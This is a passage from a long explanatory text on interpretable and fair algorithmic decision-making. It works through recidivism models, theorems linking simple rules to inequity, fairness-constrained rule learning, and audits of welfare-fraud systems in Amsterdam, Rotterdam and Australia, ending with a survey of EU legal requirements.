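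In a more informative test, Lin and colleagues used records of 1,954 people from a south-western state, with up to 15 facts about each, including employment and drug use. They measured what share of the people who later returned to prison each method had ranked in the riskier half. The share was 58% for the volunteers, 74% for an existing checklist and 80% for logistic regression. Reoffending is therefore more predictable than the Broward results suggest, at least when the records are detailed. Logistic regression is fairly readable, so this result supports Rudin's general position, but it does not show that three rules would be enough.

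### What arrest records leave out

All these accuracy figures depend on official records, mostly of arrests. Suppose 40% of the people in each of two districts reoffend, but the police catch three-quarters of reoffenders in one district and half in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model trained on them will rate people from the more heavily policed district as riskier, and testing it on more arrest records will seem to confirm that they are.

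The inputs have the same problem, because "more than three priors" partly measures how often the police charged someone. Reading the rule helps an auditor notice this, but it can't reveal the offences that the police missed. Using convictions instead of arrests removes some people who did nothing wrong, but it still leaves out undetected crimes.

### Results from Kentucky

A larger study tested whether the Broward findings hold elsewhere. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, used 1,954 people from Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky. For Kentucky they counted only new charges that led to a conviction. They predicted six categories of crime over six months and two years, and compared the best interpretable model with the best black box on each task. The differences in AUC were:

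| | Two years | Six months |
|---|---|---|
| Broward County | 0.003 to 0.017 | 0.002 to 0.026 |
| Kentucky | 0.007 to 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.015 |

These gaps are small, even though the Kentucky dataset is large enough for a flexible model to learn complex patterns. But the best interpretable models were often additive models such as EBMs, which are much longer than three rules. A shorter points-based model did worse in Kentucky. It gives one point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five earlier arrests, and converts the total into a risk of 12%, 27%, 50% or 73%. On general reoffending over two years, it performed slightly worse than the Public Safety Assessment, a published score that Kentucky's courts already used.

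Rudin also co-wrote this study, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. The systematic review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* found that logistic regression predicted reoffending about as well as more complex methods such as random forests.

Models did not transfer well between Broward County and Kentucky. For general reoffending over two years, black-box and other baseline models trained in Kentucky lost 0.035 to 0.06 of AUC when Wang and colleagues tested them in Broward. Interpretable models trained in Broward lost 0.046 to 0.12 in Kentucky. Some of this may be due to different definitions of reoffending, but reoffending also peaked at different ages, between 18 and 29 in Broward and in the early to mid-thirties in Kentucky. A rule that flags 19-year-old men may suit one place and not the other, and a local expert could spot that in a short list of rules.

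Wang and colleagues also tested two interpretable models for fairness in Kentucky. A given score meant roughly the same risk for Black and white defendants, which is close to the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. The researchers did not compare false positive rates because, they argued, courts use these scores as a range of risks and not as yes-or-no predictions.

The effect on defendants also depends on how judges use a score. Wang and colleagues cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky's use of the Public Safety Assessment, whose rules anyone can read. Within a county, release before trial rose by similar amounts for Black and white defendants. But judges in different counties applied the scores differently, and across the state white defendants benefited more.

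## A proof that simple rules can be both less accurate and less fair

The three reoffending rules had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, but so did COMPAS. That comparison doesn't show whether simplicity itself can make a rule less fair. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that under certain assumptions it does. For any simple rule that ranks people for a scarce benefit, some more complex rule selects better candidates and more people from the disadvantaged group.

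### A college that ignores essays

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of a college that simplifies admissions by no longer reading essays. Suppose 100 applicants with the same grades compete for 40 places (all the numbers are invented). Some belong to a disadvantaged group, D, whose members went to poorer schools, so fewer of them write strong essays. Applicants with a strong essay have a 90% chance of graduating and those with a weak essay have a 50% chance, whichever group they belong to.

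| | Strong essay | Weak essay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Group D | 10 | 30 | 40 |

Without the essays, all 100 applicants look the same. Each gets the pool's average score of 66%, so the college has to draw lots. On average it admits 24 people from group A and 16 from group D.

Now suppose the college first admits the ten group D applicants with strong essays. It then draws lots among the other 90 for the remaining 30 places, so one in three gets in. That adds 20 people from group A and ten from group D. The table compares these two rules with two others.

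| Rule | Strong essays among the 40 admitted | Expected to graduate | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 16 | 66% | 40% |
| Admit group D's strong essays first, then draw lots | 20 | 70% | 50% |
| Ignore essays but prefer group A | 20 | 70% | 0% |
| Read every essay | 40 | 90% | 25% |

Splitting the pool raises the graduation rate by four points and group D's share by ten. Preferring group A raises the graduation rate by the same four points but admits no one from group D. This preference raises the rate because group A's average chance of graduating is 70% and group D's is 60%, a difference that comes entirely from the essays, which nobody read.

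### The definitions and the two theorems

Kleinberg and Mullainathan use "cell" to mean a set of people who share a score. A cell's score is the average quality of its members, where "quality" means whatever the decision-maker cares about. In a simple rule, every cell fixes the values of some inputs and leaves the rest open, as a leaf of a decision tree does. At least one cell must also contain people of different quality. The college's single cell fixes the grades and leaves the essay and the group open.

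They judge a rule by its efficiency, which is the average quality of the people it admits, and its equity, which is the share of those people who come from group D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for at least one number.

They make four assumptions:

- Two people with identical inputs have the same quality, whichever group they belong to.
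- Every combination of inputs occurs in both groups.
- The better a combination of inputs is, the more group A outnumbers group D among the people who have it.
- No two different sets of people have the same average quality by coincidence.

The third is the disadvantage condition. If *f*(*x*) is the quality of people with inputs *x*, and μ(*x*, A) is the share of the population who have those inputs and belong to group A, then:

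if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′), then μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, D) > μ(*x*′, A) / μ(*x*′, D)

At the college, the ratio is 30/10 = 3 for strong essays and 30/30 = 1 for weak ones.

From these assumptions, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, there is another rule that strictly improves on it. They also prove that if a rule ignores group membership and pools people of different quality, splitting its cells by group always raises efficiency and lowers equity.

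### Why a better rule always exists

The proof starts with any simple rule and changes where a few people rank. Suppose a cell contains applicants from both groups. If the rule doesn't use group membership, the best kind of applicant in the cell includes some people from group D. Putting a few of them in their own cell gives them a higher score than the old cell had, so they move up the ranking. The people near the top are then better on average, and more of them come from group D. Alternatively, the proof moves down the ranking a few of the weakest applicants from group A.

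The hard case is a rule whose pooled cells each contain only one group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must give some applicant from group A a higher score than an applicant from group D with identical inputs. Moving a few people with those inputs out of one or both cells improves the ranking. This step needs the disadvantage condition; a difference in averages would not be enough. In one example, group A has higher average quality overall (0.182 against 0.174). But among people who have the more important of two qualifications, group D averages 0.825 and group A 0.72, and group D is also slightly ahead among people who lack it. A simple rule based on that qualification and group membership ranks group D above group A in both cases, and no other rule strictly improves on it.

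The proof moves only a few people out of a cell because moving everyone of one kind could push the rest of the cell below its neighbours. The better rule may therefore have to choose at random between people with identical records. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, for one rule, every strict improvement involves such a random choice, which would be hard to justify to the person who lost out.

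### How simplification creates a reason to discriminate

If the college reads every essay, also knowing an applicant's group doesn't help it predict whether they will graduate. Once it stops reading them, the applicant's group helps it guess what the essay would have shown, so a college that cares only about graduation has a reason to use group membership in its decisions.

Group membership can even be more useful than a real qualification. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a job that requires at least two of three skills. Suppose each person in group A has a 90% chance of having each skill, each person in group D has a 10% chance, and the groups are the same size. An employer with jobs for half the applicants can check only one fact about each. If it hires everyone with one particular skill, 91% of its hires will be qualified, compared with 97% if it hires everyone in group A.

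Some evidence suggests that employers respond to missing information in this way. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban the box" laws, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One interpretation is that employers who could no longer see the record used race to guess at it.

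### A different measure of fairness

Equity is a crude measure, because admitting unqualified people from group D raises it as much as admitting qualified ones. Agarwal (2021), in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, proves a similar result with a measure based on errors:

unfairness = α × (good applicants from D rejected) + β × (bad applicants from A accepted) + γ × (good applicants from A rejected) + δ × (bad applicants from D accepted)

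The weights α and β apply to errors that hurt group D. α must be at least as large as γ, and β must be at least as large as δ. With equal weights, the fairest rule is the most accurate one. A rule that makes no errors is perfectly fair whatever the weights, which Agarwal considers a basic requirement that equity does not meet.

The two measures can rank the same rules very differently. The last column below is a weighted count of people, in which errors that hurt group D count twice and other errors count once. Good applicants are those who would graduate.

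| Rule | Share from group D | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and group | 40% | 75 |
| Admit group D's strong essays first, then draw lots | 50% | 66 |
| Ignore essays but prefer group A | 0% | 86 |
| Read every essay | 25% | 52 |

The split pool beats the simple rule on both measures. Reading every essay is the fairest option by Agarwal's measure, but it is less fair than the simple rule by Kleinberg and Mullainathan's.

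Agarwal keeps their other assumptions but drops the disadvantage condition. For any rule that ignores group membership and pools people of different quality, he still finds another that is strictly better on accuracy, weighted errors and equity. For a wider class, which includes simple rules that do use group membership, he proves that another rule strictly improves accuracy and weighted errors without reducing equity. If the disadvantage condition is restored, equity strictly improves too.

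### How far the theorems reach

Neither theorem implies that replacing a simple rule with a black box would make decisions fairer. The better rule at the college came from someone who knew every applicant's quality and looked for a change that helped group D. A model trained only for accuracy would produce nearly the same decisions as reading every essay, which raises the graduation rate to 90% but cuts group D's share from 40% to 25%. Kleinberg and Mullainathan work through a similar case, in which the most accurate rule is less equitable than a simple one at some admission rates.

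The better rule also treats people with identical essays differently depending on their group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend this as a way to undo the harm done by simplifying, and point out that "group" could mean something colleges often consider, such as living in a poor area. Where the law forbids using group membership, accuracy and equity can conflict again. At this college, a rule that ignores group can admit more people with strong essays only by admitting fewer people from group D.

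Pooling and readability are also different properties. The general version of the theorem covers any rule, however complicated, that ignores group membership and gives people of different quality the same score. A neural network that never receives the essays pools applicants just as a short rule does. The proofs don't cover linear models such as points-based scores, because these can give nearly everyone a different score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether a similar result holds for linear models.

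The proof assumes that the decision-maker knows the true outcome, which is its hardest assumption to meet in practice. With arrest records, for example, splitting a cell could rank some people higher only because the police had watched them less. Estimates for small cells are also unreliable. The college would have to estimate the 90% graduation rate from past students, and if only ten of them came from group D and wrote strong essays, the estimate could easily be 15 points off. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that avoiding this kind of error is a good reason to keep models simple, but argue that doing so reduces equity.

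Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, objects more broadly that a mathematical trade-off between two measures does not by itself establish a conflict between the values behind them. Part of the value of a readable rule is that people can find its faults and contest its decisions, which these models do not represent.

### Learning rules under a fairness limit

A more constructive response is to keep the rules short and make fairness part of the search. A method called Fair CG does this for rule sets. It chooses rules that minimise errors, subject to a limit on their total length and a limit, ε, on the difference between two groups:

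|true positive rate of group 1 − true positive rate of group 2| ≤ ε

This condition is called equality of opportunity. A stricter one, equalised odds, puts the same limit on the difference in false positive rates.

The number of possible rules is far too large to list, so the algorithm starts with a small pool and adds to it, a technique called column generation. It first solves an easier version of the problem in which it can use fractions of rules. The solution gives each positive case a price, which is roughly how much the total error would fall if some rule covered that case. The algorithm then looks for a new rule with a negative cost:

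cost = negative cases covered − total price of the positive cases covered + λ × length of the rule

Suppose a rule covers three negative cases and ten positive cases weighted at 0.5 each, has a length of 3, and λ is 0.2. Its score is 3 − 5 + 0.6 = −1.4, which is negative, so the algorithm adds it to the pool. A fairness limit changes the weights. If the current rules miss too many positive cases in one group, those cases get more weight. When no useful rules are left, or time runs out, the algorithm picks the final set from the pool.

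On ProPublica's reoffending data, a rule set learned without a fairness limit was 67.2% accurate on new cases. Its false negative rates for Black defendants and others differed by 20 percentage points, and its false positive rates by 22. Setting ε to 5 points for both gaps reduced accuracy to 65.1% and the gaps to 1 and 3.4 points, respectively. On the adult census data, limiting the gap in true positive rates to 2.5 points reduced accuracy from 82.8% to 81.7%. These losses are small, but even the original rules were not very accurate on the reoffending data.

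The fairer reoffending rules are short enough to print:

```
IF not Black AND score factor AND under 45       THEN predict reoffending
IF Black AND score factor AND misdemeanour
   AND male AND under 45                         THEN predict reoffending
OTHERWISE                                        predict no reoffending
```

A reader can quickly find several problems with the rules. They set different conditions for Black people and everyone else, which a court might not accept even though the aim is to reduce a disparity. They flag a young Black man who meets the other conditions if his charge is a misdemeanour but not if it is a felony. "Score factor" seems to mean a medium or high COMPAS score, in which case the rules depend on a score whose formula is secret.

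The rules also never flag a Black woman, so they miss every Black woman who reoffends. The fairness limit didn't prevent this because it compared only two racial groups, and Black women who reoffended made up 3% of the data. The developers suggest treating Black men, Black women, white men and white women as four groups and limiting the gap between each pair.

### Fairness among equally accurate models

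Fair CG finds one fair rule set at a time. In *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) instead calculate the least and most favourable treatment a group can get from any model of a given size and accuracy. They study points-based scores and decision diagrams, which include rule lists. Their method first finds the lowest possible error, then searches the models close to that error (the Rashomon set) for those with the most extreme fairness values.

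One of their datasets records which credit card customers in Taiwan missed a payment. The table shows the share of men a model predicts will default minus the share of women, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the model flags women more often. With a margin of 1%, a model's error can exceed the best model's error by up to 1% of the gap between the best model's error and that of a model that gives everyone the most common answer.

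| Model and maximum size | Range at a 1% margin | Range at a 10% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Points-based score, 15 weights | −16.0 to +5.9 | −21.5 to +12.0 |
| Points-based score, 9 weights | no such model | −12.4 to −0.9 |
| Decision diagram, 7 nodes | −27.9 to +19.3 | −31.0 to +22.9 |
| Decision diagram, 4 nodes | −27.2 to +18.1 | −29.2 to +20.2 |

With 15 weights, a lender could choose a score that flags men more often or one that flags women more often, with almost no loss of accuracy. With nine weights, even the score most favourable to women flags them slightly more often than men. On the reoffending data, every five-weight score within a 20% margin flagged Black defendants more often than others, by at least 18.7 points on average. So limiting the size of a points-based score can also make a disadvantage to one group unavoidable, although the theorems don't cover such scores.

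Decision diagrams lost very little of their range when cut from seven nodes to four. But each node can test a weighted sum of many inputs, so a four-node diagram may be harder to read than its size suggests. The results also depend on how fairness is measured. On the adult census data, every score with fewer than 20 weights (again within a 20% margin) predicted high incomes for a larger share of men than of women. But among people who actually had high incomes, some scores of every size favoured women.

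Langlade and colleagues go too far in calling discrimination against women certifiably inevitable for nine-weight credit scores within the 10% margin. The figures are averages over five training samples of 500 people each, and the results varied so much between samples that at least one sample must have allowed a score that flagged men more often. The ranges also describe the training data, and the gaps could be different for new customers.

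These calculations could matter in court. In US employment law, a company can defend a practice that disadvantages a group as a "business necessity" if no less discriminatory alternative would meet its needs. Langlade and colleagues suggest that their method could be used to test such claims, and that a legal requirement for very small models might justify a disparity. A company that chose the size limit itself would have a much weaker defense, since allowing a few more weights might remove the disparity. The company would still have to search for the fairer model, because training for accuracy alone is unlikely to find it. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows mathematically that picking at random among equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than searching for the fairest one.

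## Welfare checks in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Australia

In 2019, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. To make it fair, its developers picked a readable model, left out protected traits, tested it for bias and corrected some of the bias they found. When they tried it on real applicants in 2023, different biases appeared, and the city cancelled the project that November.

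Most of the evidence on Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm, comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an audit by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom that had already analysed Rotterdam's model. Rotterdam had used that black-box model for a similar task, and Australia had used a rule that anyone could calculate by hand.

### How Smart Check chose whom to investigate

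In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and can refer suspicious ones to the city's investigators. The investigators can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the person's home, and the investigation may delay payments. They find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases, according to a city adviser's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

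Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworker's first reading of a welfare application. Amsterdam wanted to conduct fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them. The city predicted that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model was an explainable boosting machine, which adds together curves that people can read and edit. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Each application got a score between 0 and 1, and those scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

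Leaving out protected traits fitted the city's guidance. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) attributes many biases to models that base decisions on sensitive information such as age or gender. But Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, so it could pick up the habits of the staff who carried them out. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective judgement.

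The mix of past cases caused another problem. More than half of them carried that label, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. Suppose that exactly half of the training cases but only 7% of ordinary applications are worth investigating, and that nothing else differs. A score of 0.56 then overstates the risk enormously:

- In the training data, the odds are 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27.
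- Among ordinary applications, they are 1.27 × 7 / 93 = 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%.

The city would be investigating people with a one-in-eleven chance of a real problem. To flag only those with at least a 56% chance, it would need a cut-off of about 0.94. Reading the model's curves would not reveal the error, because it is entirely in the baseline that the model adds to every applicant's score.

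### Error rates in the first model

In 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate (wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating) | 43.9% | 25.9% |
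| False discovery rate (wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged) | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| False positive share (wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group) | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on every measure except the false discovery rate. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups have different base rates. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate shows that 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group were not worth investigating. About half of the people across both groups were worth investigating, so they were probably not a typical mix of applicants.

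The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. But the false positive share also depends on how many people in a group have done nothing wrong, and this made the disparity look smaller. The share was 29% higher for non-Dutch applicants, while the false positive rate, which would matter more to someone who has done nothing wrong, was 70% higher.

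The gaps by nationality and sex were larger. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they automate a task. They made the opposite errors, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others.

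### How reweighting works

The developers responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count more than others. Computer scientists usually calculate the weights like this:

weight = number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated / actual number of cases

Suppose the data contain 600 people with a Western nationality and 400 with a non-Western one, and half of the 1,000 were worth investigating (the numbers are invented). If nationality made no difference, half of each group would be worth investigating.

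| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

The algorithm then trains as before, except that an error on a case counts in proportion to its weight. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as these. Nationality affects only the weights, so the finished model still doesn't need nationality as an input.

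Reweighting works by making proxies less useful. If people with many past addresses are more often non-Western, the number of addresses helps to predict the original labels partly because it separates the two groups. Once both groups have the same weighted rate of 50%, separating them no longer helps. The curve for addresses should then flatten, unless the number of addresses also predicts problems within each group.

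The method treats the difference between the groups as a fault in the data. That is reasonable if caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants. But if migrants did make more mistakes on their forms, perhaps because the forms were in Dutch, the weights would hide a real pattern and could make the model less accurate.

On the test data, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted. Internal tests also found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the model still wrongly flagged men more often than women. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants had grown. The city told reporters that it had not checked whether applicants had children.

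The gap in false discovery rates also grew. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than flags on Dutch applicants. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants removes mostly doubtful cases, while flagging more Dutch applicants adds doubtful cases to their group.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that treating migrants equally as a whole would not guarantee equal treatment for migrant women, or for migrant women in a particular district. The developers could have added weights for such subgroups, but each further division leaves fewer past cases for estimating the weights.

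### The pilot

The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, also opposed the project. Its objections persuaded the developers to use fewer inputs and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council asked them to stop altogether. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city went ahead, and in 2023 it ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model.

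Smart Check flagged benefit applications for investigation, but employees made the final decisions. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes what happened after a flag. One employee checked whether the application needed investigating, another investigated it, and someone in a different department made the decision. Staff had training and written instructions meant to stop them from trusting the score too much. They could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

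The model was supposed to reduce investigations but led to more of them, and its flags were about as likely to be right as caseworkers' had been. Two disparities had also reversed since the first test. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low, as would be expected from the mix of training cases. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. Nobody has explained the reversal, though the weights may have overcorrected for people who differed from those in the old investigations.

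The difference may also be partly due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants. A 22% difference would then mean that about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least this large would appear nearly one time in five. A pilot of this size can reveal a large disparity but can't rule out a moderate one.

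Reports also conflict on whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, found that the model had fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check did no better than caseworkers depends on figures from an earlier period.

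The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project instead, and later said he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on development and another €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers, despite the biases it had found in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a choice, and not a neutral one. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

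### What the curves revealed and what they missed

The readable model made some kinds of scrutiny easy. Its fifteen inputs were few enough for a committee of welfare recipients to debate, and the reporters could invent an applicant and see how each fact changed the score. An investigator could have told a real applicant which facts had raised their score.

But none of this revealed the disparities between groups. The model had no curve for nationality, gender or parenthood, so the city had to match the model's predictions to data it never received. Only the pilot's outcomes revealed the reversal. Outsiders found the problem with parents because they thought to test for it.

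An additive model does allow a useful combination of reading and testing. The average difference in score between two groups is exactly the sum of the average differences for each input. These figures are invented:

| Input | Average points, non-Dutch | Average points, Dutch | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of addresses | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Earlier benefits | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Assets | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
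| Total | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Here the number of addresses accounts for two-thirds of the gap, so a developer would know which curve to question. This calculation can't establish whether the number of addresses is a fair reason for suspicion, and it requires every applicant's record and nationality.

Lighthouse Reports never had those records, because European privacy law prevented the city from sharing them. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This let outsiders measure error rates without seeing anyone's file, but they had to trust the city to run the tests correctly. The city could not reproduce its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some of its figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its earlier bias report.

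The city's public Algorithm Register is much less informative than this audit. The city last edited the Smart Check entry in September 2025, nearly two years after the cancellation. The entry lists the system as out of use but still describes it as fairer than current practice on almost all sensitive traits and better than staff at choosing whom to investigate. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted both claims. Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, studied the ten largest Dutch cities and found their public information about algorithms inadequate. Eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for answering the group's records requests.

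### Rotterdam's 500 trees

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The consultancy Accenture helped build the model. It consisted of 500 boosted trees with up to nine questions each, so anyone reading all of it would have to read up to 4,500 questions. Its 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

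The Rotterdam audit took far longer to begin than Amsterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes nearly two years of records requests and negotiations. Rotterdam first released the source code and a list of inputs, then the trained model. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each input instead. The journalists found that the city had accidentally included the underlying records, without names, in the file containing the charts.

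Because they had both the model and the records, they could test each input by changing it, as a tester could with gender in the census data. They scored one copy of the data with everyone set to "man" and another with everyone set to "woman", and did the same for combinations of traits. In each copy, they counted the people who scored above the cutoff for the riskiest tenth of the original data.

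| Comparison | Ratio of people flagged |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch and people with good Dutch | 2.2 |
| Mothers with money problems and men with the opposite traits | almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | more than 5 |

The comparison by language is the most relevant to ethnic bias, because language skills were the strongest proxy for ethnicity the journalists could find. Some imaginary people in these copies may combine traits that no real person has, such as being over 60 with a small child, but tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

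Age affected the risk score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative training set of the same size would have included about 880.

Rotterdam's model wasn't accurate either. In the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better than choosing people at random. A random check found some kind of violation in about 21% of cases, so the model might have found one in about 32%. The model's code included a script to check for bias, but the city never ran it. Rotterdam says other internal checks found bias, and that it suspended the model in 2021 after changing the inputs four times without solving the problem.

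Auditing a model made of 15 curves would have been less work. If such a model has no terms for pairs of inputs, each curve shows how one input affects everyone's score. In Rotterdam's trees, an input's effect depended on the person's other traits, so the journalists had to rescore the whole dataset for each change to an input. They also had to keep more than 130 links between inputs consistent. For example, someone recorded as a parent had to have at least one child.

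Most of the delay, though, came from secrecy. Amsterdam handed over its documents and code at once, and the audit took eight months. A city that withheld an interpretable model, such as an explainable boosting machine, could have delayed an audit for just as long.

Each audit was also limited by gaps in its data that had nothing to do with how readable the model was. In Rotterdam, the journalists had individual records but did not know who had actually broken the rules, so they could show whom the model flagged but could not calculate a false positive rate. In Amsterdam, they had error rates for each group but no individual records.

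### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that recipients could check by hand. Welfare payments depended on a person's income each fortnight. From 2015 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared this average with the income they had reported. If the average was higher and the person did not prove it wrong, the system raised a debt.

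Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for 13 fortnights on benefits. The rule spreads her income evenly over the year, at A$750 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified formula), she appears to have been overpaid A$300 in each of the 13 fortnights, and she gets a bill for A$3,900 that she doesn't owe.

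Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, often by contacting employers. The scheme removed most of this human review and left recipients to find old payslips. Critics identified the flaw by early 2017, but the government kept relying on averaging until late 2019. It unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging would require a change in the law, but the scheme went ahead without one. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. It recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine the rules behind them.

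### What EU law requires

Robodebt would probably have broken EU privacy law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. The article covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple the rule. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law authorises, all with safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, a person can at least demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

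It is harder to say whether Article 22 applies to Smart Check, because employees reviewed every flag. But in a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. Article 22 might therefore apply if a city's staff nearly always followed the score, even though a person signed each decision.

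The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025, the court held in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that this means an understandable account of how someone's data led to the result, and that a complex formula is not enough. A city could draw such an account directly from an explainable boosting machine, but for a model with 500 trees it would need a post-hoc explanation, which might give the wrong reasons.

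The EU's AI Act adds more specific duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits. Its definition of AI leaves out rules written entirely by people, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably escape it. These are the main provisions on explanation and human oversight as of December 2026:

| Provision | What it requires | When it applies to welfare systems |
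|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions, with safeguards such as human intervention | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it | From 2 December 2027, or by 2 August 2030 for most systems already in use by then |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A clear explanation, on request, of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | Since 2 August 2026, but possibly without effect until Article 14 applies |

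Article 14 should already have applied, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems. The 16-month delay also applies to Article 26, which requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A welfare system that a city introduces before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless the city significantly changes its design.

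Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the act, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. It gives rights to people seriously affected by a decision who believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A city could argue that no system meets the definition until then. Someone refused benefits today would have a safer claim under the GDPR, if the decision was automated enough to fall under Article 22.

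Outcome tests became easier on 27 July 2026, when Article 4a began allowing organisations to use sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. The article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires them to restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. A city that only uses a system may run such tests but doesn't have to. From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for bias.

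## Flagging US veterans at risk of suicide

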